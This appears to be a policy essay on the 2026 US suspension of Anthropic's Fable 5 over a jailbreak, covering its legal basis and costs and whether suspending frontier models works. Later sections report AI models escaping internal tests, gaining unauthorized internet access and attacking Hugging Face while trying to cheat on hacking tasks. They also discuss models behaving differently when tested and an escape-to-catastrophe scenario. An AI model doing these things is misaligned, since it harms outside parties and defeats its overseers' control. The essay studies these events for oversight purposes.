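In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at finding security holes in software, and that only a small group of partners would get it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to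 show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump specified that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, so agencies could still use any powers they had under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

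On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only partners in Anthropic's defensive security programme, Project Glasswing, could use it. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

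Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon alerted the government, according to a press account on Rep. Sam Liccardo's website. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

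Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce doesn't publish these letters, which it regularly uses to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. None had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chatbot has no licence to suspend, but the letter imposed a new licence requirement that Anthropic couldn't meet that evening, which had the same effect.

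### Why the order stopped everyone

US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, identifies this "deemed export" rule as the reason nationality mattered so much. A Canadian student in Boston counted as foreign, so blocking users outside the country wouldn't have been enough. An internet address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality. When another company's software called the model, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of that company's users too.

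The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, so the company had no time to set up nationality checks. A few weeks' notice might have let it keep serving at least some American businesses that could vouch for their staff.

An order that named countries would have been easier to obey. OpenAI blocked users in Italy within days in 2023, and Anthropic could presumably have blocked users in China and Russia the same way. But a foreign intelligence service could easily have evaded such a block by appearing to be in the United States. If Commerce thought Fable 5 was dangerous in the hands of a foreign government, it had a reason to want more than a block by location.

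Anthropic's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports if they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

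It is doubtful that anything was exported. When somebody abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers, and the user receives only the answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that using cloud software remotely isn't an export unless the company also transfers the technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

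Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The government could reply that the old opinions suit ordinary software better than a model that can hack. Accounting software gives a customer abroad a set of accounts, but a jailbroken model might give them a working attack, even though the weights don't cross the border. This is a good argument for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for reading that change into the 2018 act.

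Another problem with the second ground is that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that public facts could support a finding that foreign military intelligence services might misuse the models, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The rule's list of countries would have little purpose if Commerce could justify that requirement by arguing that spies can open accounts in friendly countries, since they can do that with almost any online service.

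It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. Earlier rules dealt with a model's weights or source code, and Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify one.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether Commerce had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model, and what would make it lift the order.

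Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because is-informed letters don't go through the process used for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This may be a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, which provides for such letters, but it doesn't address the process that the members of Congress had asked about, which belongs to the other ground.

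If Commerce's reading of the law is right, its power extends well beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI through the cloud could need a licence for its foreign customers, and perhaps for its foreign engineers. The firm also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with the attacks these particular models might help carry out.

### A customer goes to court

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a start-up with employees in Canada, had built its product around Fable 5. On 23 June it filed a complaint in federal court in Washington asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

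Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It also said that every day of the order disrupted its product and operations (Gizmodo, *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*).

Legion's best argument is probably the one about exceeding the act. It is one of the few arguments that the limits on court review of export controls allow, and the old opinions on remote access support it.

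The complaint is the last reported step in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The controls ended a week after Legion filed it, leaving little for a judge to cancel. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to order, unless the government action is likely to happen again and ends too quickly for a court to review. An 18-day halt is short enough, but Legion would also need to show that it is reasonably likely to face another one. If the court dismisses the case on this ground, it will not rule on whether the order was legal.

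### The Amazon report and Anthropic's reply

The table compares the public evidence. Everything in the last column is Anthropic's own claim.

| | Amazon, the government and press accounts | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak exposed | Press accounts described unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks | A few simple, previously known flaws, and code showing how to exploit one of them |
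| Whether other models could do it | No comparison made public with the order | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested produced the same exploit code |
| Why the government acted | Its own "evaluation of the risks", according to Kessler | One narrow jailbreak, described to the company verbally |
| Strength of the safeguards | The government makes "its own independent assessments", according to Kessler | Government testers agree that they are extraordinarily strong |

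Anthropic's comparison is its best evidence. The models that found the same flaws included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This weakens the military-intelligence ground in particular, since China's spies don't need Fable 5 for something a Chinese model already does.

But the comparison shows only that Amazon's researchers didn't get any unusual capability out of Fable 5. Someone using the same jailbreak on harder tasks might have. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak had released even part of that ability, attackers would have gained something they couldn't get from GPT-5.5. Anthropic says the jailbreak released none of it. The obvious test is to try the jailbreak on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. The government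 may have done this, but it didn't publish any result with the order.

The break-even rule shows why this matters so much. A stop prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't have caused with another model:

p × (harm with Fable 5 − harm with other models) > cost of stopping

Suppose that stopping Fable 5 costs $5 million a day and that attackers who can jailbreak it would cause $50 million of harm a day. If they could still cause $48 million with other models, the stop prevents at most $2 million and isn't worthwhile even if the jailbreak is certain to work. If they could cause only $10 million with other models, the stop prevents up to $40 million, and a 12.5% chance that the jailbreak works is enough to justify the cost.

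One drawback of halting the models is lost security, because defenders also use them to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. On 14 June more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Their letter is good evidence that the halt inconvenienced defenders, but not of how dangerous the jailbreak was, unless the signatories had seen the Amazon report.

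Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a halt, almost every new frontier model would be stopped. This is a fair objection to a general rule, although Commerce could say it was judging one unusually capable model. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

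### The terms of return

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and they could resume using the model without sorting their staff by nationality. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5.

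Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This makes sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. If a developer knows its users, a restriction on who can use a model can be much narrower than a complete stop.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. It was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other US and foreign partners. Anthropic got its models back faster than most drug companies get a clinical hold lifted, but it had no published rules like the FDA's to consult on what to expect. The terms come from Anthropic's announcement, which doesn't distinguish what Commerce demanded from what the company offered.

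The main repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If they are, repeated attempts would weaken the protection, since someone who succeeds once in 100 attempts has an even chance of getting through within 69. Anthropic also watches for misuse and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should make repeated attempts riskier. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

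The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Even a small error rate can affect a lot of people, because hardly anyone who asks for help with code is an attacker. Suppose users send 10 million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the reported technique. A classifier that catches 99 of those but also blocks one in 200 of the rest would stop about 50,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 500 for each dangerous one.

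Wrongly blocking a request does fairly little harm, because Fable 5 tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the people most affected are probably programmers looking for errors in their own software, since some of those errors are security flaws.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Kessler named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. Anthropic reports that CAISI considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what justified an immediate worldwide order. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or may have thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model.

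Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, including time to test their safeguards. When it finds a serious jailbreak, it has promised to tell officials quickly and share its fix for them to test. It also promised staff and computing power for government research. These promises could be more useful than the classifier, because the next dangerous jailbreak will probably work differently. But Anthropic set no deadlines for keeping them and no penalties for breaking them.

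Anthropic has also begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher the more it adds to what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work an attacker has to do, and the easier it is to find out about. Officials could use such a scale to set an evidentiary threshold, which they lacked in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. But AI developers have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so the government would need to score jailbreaks itself.

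Commerce kept the power to stop the models again. The rule on is-informed letters hasn't changed, and Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The government's defence

The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this, but said Commerce's decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He described the order as a step toward objective standards that the whole government would use to review frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether public rules would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

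There is a reasonable case for what Commerce did on 12 June. It had a report from a credible company that a safeguard had failed on a model its maker described as extremely good at hacking. An attacker with Mythos-level help for even a few days could have done irreversible damage. Commerce could hardly have published the jailbreak as proof. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an attack on the policy from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

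Urgency explains acting without a hearing, but it is a poor reason for withholding the details from Anthropic, which already had the model and was best placed to fix it. When the FDA stops a drug trial by telephone, it still gives the company written reasons. Urgency also doesn't explain why Commerce couldn't at least publish the conditions for returning the model to service once the immediate danger had passed.

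Members of both parties criticised the approach at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a private letter also regulates the company that receives it, and other companies can't use it to learn how to avoid getting one.

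Commerce had a more transparent option. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could publish a control in its export list's holding category for newly identified technologies, once it has decided which technical features of a model worry it. That would take longer than sending a letter, but every developer would know what was restricted.

### GPT-5.6

Some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two have been in court since. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

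OpenAI's experience makes targeting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but held back at the White House's request, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company called the limited launch a short-term step and did not want it to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

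GPT-5.6 was delayed rather than suspended, so nobody lost a service they were already using. OpenAI could also legally refuse the request it received, while Anthropic was under an order. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might happen if it refused.

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the government was now licensing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had always amounted to involuntary preapproval, and that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, was more cautious. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the order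 expanded voluntary oversight but stopped short of formal licensing, and warned that developers who opt out could leave gaps.

Kessler's testimony supports the critics, because it describes a threat that makes the framework voluntary only in a fairly weak sense. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

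Still, it's uncertain how strong the threat is. Anthropic's halt lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days a developer might spend on a government review, so a company expecting an equally long halt might skip the review and take the risk. But the next halt could be longer, since no published rule limits it. The review may also delay a release by much less than 30 days, because a company can let the government test a model while it finishes its own tests.

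Keeping the system informal also protects it from legal challenges. Just Security argued in an article on the executive order that any attempt to impose mandatory licensing without a statute would quickly fail in court. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge. A company under a licensing law would have a published standard to meet and usually a way to appeal. Frontier developers now seem to need the government's approval for some releases without either protection. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would put the power to stop a model into law.

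### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. The administration had shown a preview to the largest companies but mostly left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so small developers can't prepare for the review as their biggest competitors can.

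The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a developer that took part could also share its model with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

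Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses interest the National Security Agency. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the rest of the process, such as how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can object. The FDA publishes its procedure for clinical holds without revealing anything about a particular drug.

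Publishing the procedure would also make favouritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other's. If the criteria for choosing partners were secret, the excluded committee might never find out, and even if it did, it could not point to a published rule to show that the choice was improper.

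## Testing whether suspension suits frontier AI

The stops on aircraft, drug trials and robotaxis worked best when five conditions held:

- the company could take the product out of use
- the danger came from public use, not from the company's own work on the product
- investigators could trace the incident to a cause
- somebody could check that the repair worked
- people who lost the product didn't switch to something equally dangerous

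When a condition failed, the stop achieved less. For instance, nobody outside Waymo seems to have checked its software update before its cars returned to freeways, and the cars drove into construction zones again. All five conditions are in doubt for frontier AI, some much more than others.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

Much of the debate has been about approving AI models before release rather than suspending them afterwards. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) had already examined how well this would work.

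Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This suits drugs because each drug is a particular molecule from a known company, selling one secretly is hard, and doctors know which harms to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials.

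Carpenter and Ezell found frontier AI a poor match. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Nobody has established the warning signs of an AI catastrophe, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis similarly didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

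But Carpenter and Ezell said their argument was not an "impossibility result". American drug law began in 1906 by letting the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. It did not require approval before sale until the 1930s.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) responds to this argument by citing Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If AI is similar, evidence is lacking partly because there is no regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, also favours approval for frontier AI, but recommends that the government do considerable preparation first.

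Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a later reply responding to events that year, accepts that the drug model fits AI badly in general. It makes an exception for hacking, because a model either can or can't exploit a particular software flaw, and officials can base a threshold on that. This argument is persuasive about what a model can do, but such a test doesn't measure how much harm people will do with the model.

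Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects to the delay that FDA-style approval would cause. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models are obsolete within 10 to 15 months. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes such approval but considers the informal system that stopped Fable 5 worse in some ways. An approval agency would at least have to give technical reasons, whereas nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe enough to return.

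A suspension power avoids part of this dispute because a regulator who acts after an incident doesn't have to predict the danger, and people can use the model until something goes wrong. But the regulator still has to define the product and find out what is happening inside the company.

### Recalling a model

A hosted model is easier to recall than an aircraft or a drug. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone on the day it received the government's letter. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, through the labels that Anthropic's coding tool adds to their work. Fable 5's share of their labelled work fell from 82% to under 1%.

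Nobody can suspend a model with open weights. Users can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are.

| Estimate | Date | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
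| Epoch AI, overall ability | May 2026 | 4 months |

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The US government's testers at CAISI reached a similar result to AISI's, finding that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, could hack about as well as a closed Anthropic model from February.

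If open models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones, an open model will match Fable 5's hacking ability around the turn of the year. After that, no suspension order could take that ability away from the public.

Even so, a few months can be useful, because defenders with access to the strongest models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent tool. But they have to get the fixes to users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

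Open models therefore need the most attention before release, since a regulator who misjudges a hosted model can still stop it later. The US voluntary framework instead reviews certain closed models and so far leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### When the danger is inside the company

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, reported an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during internal tests.

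According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than its products have. The models gained unauthorized internet access, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing.

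Suspending ChatGPT would not have prevented the attack. The incident also undermines an assumption behind most suspensions, that a product is safer once it is back with its maker. Boeing flew the grounded MAX without passengers, and Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. But an AI model may be more dangerous in testing than in public use, because testers remove safeguards to learn what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell raised a related concern in 2024, that somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that fails in development sits on a shelf.

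A law could also cover internal use, as a clinical hold covers a company's own experiments. Finding out about a danger in time is harder. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the unusual behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a first security incident on 5 July didn't realise its significance. The company's monitoring flagged suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. A regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the danger no sooner than the company's leaders did.

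OpenAI then voluntarily quarantined the research model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. As with Waymo's pause in May, OpenAI itself decides when to lift these measures.

Unreleased models carried out only part of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that OpenAI released widely that month, also copied some private test data from Hugging Face. A regulator would have had good reason to ask whether the public version could do the same with its safeguards on. An internal incident can therefore justify examining a product even if it doesn't justify suspending it.

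### Tracing an incident to a cause

After a crash, investigators can look for a broken part, but an inspector can't usually identify the weights that caused a model's action. A model's behaviour also depends on what the user typed, which tools it had and how a customer had modified it. When someone misuses a model, investigators may never trace the harm back to it. A hospital that finds malicious code on its computers can't easily tell whether an AI model helped to write it, let alone which one.

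But a developer can keep a far more detailed record than most investigators have. OpenAI's record included the reasoning its models wrote as they worked, and the company used it to reconstruct the July attack day by day. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trying to cheat on tasks that seemed impossible, and that rewards during training may have encouraged this.

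This is a fuller explanation than Baidu had given for the Wuhan outage by September, but OpenAI took 36 days after its disclosure to publish it. In the first week, executives at other AI companies asked for basic details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but even they presumably depended on the records OpenAI had kept.

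A regulator doesn't always need to know the cause before lifting a suspension. The FDA let Intellia's trials resume while the cause of the liver damage was still unknown, on terms meant to limit the harm if it happened again. A developer could likewise limit who uses a model and what it can connect to. But without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether the company's other models have the same fault.

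The threat of suspension can make evidence harder to get, because it gives a company a reason to hide incidents. Suppose that an 18-day stop costs a developer $5 million a day, or $90 million in total, and that reporting an incident is certain to cause one. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out, orders the same stop and adds a fine of F million dollars. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

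10% × (90 + F) > 90, or F > 810

The fine would have to exceed $810 million, nine times the cost of the stop. Companies also have other reasons to be honest, such as their reputation and their staff's consciences. But Cruise left the worst part out of its account of a single accident, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack only after the victim had announced it.

### Checking a repair

OpenAI's first repair in July failed almost immediately. After the models' activity caused an outage, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected system without understanding what the models were doing with it. By 8 July, the day the team finished, the models had found another way onto the internet.

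A jailbreak is hard to repair for a similar reason. The developer can block a reported technique but can't show that no other would work. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings about Fable 5 and thought that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If so, a good test result would be weak evidence that the repair had worked, a problem that aircraft regulators don't have.

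Testing an AI model for a narrow fault, though, is unusually easy, as it was with Grok's image safeguards. The regulator can test an exact copy of the product, nobody has to get hurt, and a computer can make thousands of attempts in a day. If 3,000 varied attempts at a known jailbreak all fail, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. Intellia would probably need years to get comparable evidence, even about a much more common danger.

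The word "similar" limits what such a test can prove. The test can show that the developer has fixed a particular vulnerability, but it provides little evidence about techniques that nobody has tried. A regulator that suspends a model over one jailbreak can therefore verify the repair fairly well, but it may never get the evidence it needs to reinstate one that seemed too dangerous in general.

### Whether rivals fill the gap

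People who lose access to a suspended AI model may switch to a more dangerous one, whereas passengers could switch to safer aircraft when the FAA grounded the MAX.

The security professionals who wrote to the government in June called Anthropic's models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They named several alternatives, including an open Chinese model, and Anthropic's own comparison supported them. According to Defense One (2026), they also wrote that Fable 5's protections were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day. By contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks.

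Suspending a model could therefore increase the harm. Suppose 100 attackers try to use a hosted model and its safeguards stop 95 of them. If the regulator suspends that model, all 100 switch to an open model that refuses no requests but is capable enough to help only 40 of them succeed. The number of successful attackers rises from five to 40.

This objection is strongest when the danger is an ability that several models share. If a new frontier model can do something dangerous that no rival can, suspending it removes that danger for as long as its lead lasts. Substitution also matters less if the model itself is faulty. If a model deletes files that users told it to keep, they can avoid the problem by moving to a competitor, provided the competitor doesn't have the same fault. The escapes at both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that different companies' models may share some faults.

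Over several years, suspensions could also create rivals. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see the United States limit access to its best models have a strong incentive to build their own or find a less restrictive supplier. Each American suspension might then prevent less harm than the last.

### What the June outage cost

The outage lasted 19 days for Fable 5's users, because access returned the day after the controls ended. It was a natural experiment, since all of them lost the model at once for reasons unrelated to their work. Hua compared the 297 developers with 8,908 others who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were merged into the project within seven days.

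That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5. The margin of error runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so there may have been no effect. The developers also did not slow down during the outage. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the outage and 5.2 after it returned.

They probably lost so little because they had a good fallback. Opus 4.8 accounted for 75% of their labelled work during the outage, although it scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a popular coding benchmark. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, they used it for only 27% of that work. Some may have found the older model good enough, and others may have disliked the new restrictions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions complaints about blocked biology questions and coding tasks.

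The study could easily have missed a real loss. More than 92% of these developers' pull requests already succeeded before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had merged 95% of their own changes. The measure therefore shows whether developers considered their work finished, but not how long it took or how good it was. The study also covers only public projects and people who had used the model for at most three days before losing it. A business like Legion LegalTech, which had built its product around Fable 5, could suffer badly without affecting the average.

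A stop would disrupt more work if users had no fallback. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in January 2026 with colleagues who didn't. The users completed more pull requests, and the gain persisted over almost four months. Engineers who lost every such tool at once would probably lose much of that gain. They could lose every tool even if the order named only one developer, for example if a fault in its training affected all its models and its customers had no contract with a competitor.

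Nobody seems to have measured what security teams lost in June. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, worried more about the precedent. If developers fear a similar order, they may remove abilities that defenders use to find flaws, and that loss would continue long after the suspended model returned. The signatories also wanted the government to give companies time to fix problems before it enforces a rule. A delay would let security teams finish urgent work, but it would also give attackers the same extra days.

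Defenders can switch models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. A security team that worries about losing access to a hosted model has good reason to keep an open one ready, since no order can switch it off.

### Two invented cases

The break-even probability is again the daily cost of stopping divided by the daily harm that stopping would prevent. That harm excludes anything attackers could still do with another model or with a copy beyond the regulator's reach.

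Suppose a company reports a jailbreak that makes a popular model help with one kind of cyberattack. If the report is right, attackers will use the model to cause $20 million of harm a day, but they could cause $18 million of that with other models. Suspending the model would therefore prevent at most $2 million of harm a day and would cost $5 million a day, so it isn't worthwhile.

A filter might be. If it blocks enough harmless requests to cost users $200,000 a day and prevents $1.6 million of harm, it is worthwhile when

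p > $200,000 / $1,600,000 = 12.5%

The regulator can estimate some of these numbers. Its staff can find out within days whether the jailbreak works and whether rival models give the same help. They can also test how many ordinary requests the filter blocks. But they would have to guess the $20 million, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used and nobody can count future attacks.

Now suppose tests suggest a widely used model might escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Suspending the model would cost $50 million a day. The expected harm depends on the daily chance that a model with this fault causes the catastrophe.

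| Daily chance of catastrophe if the fault is real | Expected harm a day | Stop if the fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | Never worthwhile |

Nobody can yet say which row is right. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, and a test can show that a model can do something dangerous but not how often it would. The probability of the fault is also uncertain, because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Even the $10 trillion is arbitrary. Putting a figure on human extinction, for instance, requires deciding how much the lives of future generations count, and more testing can't settle that.

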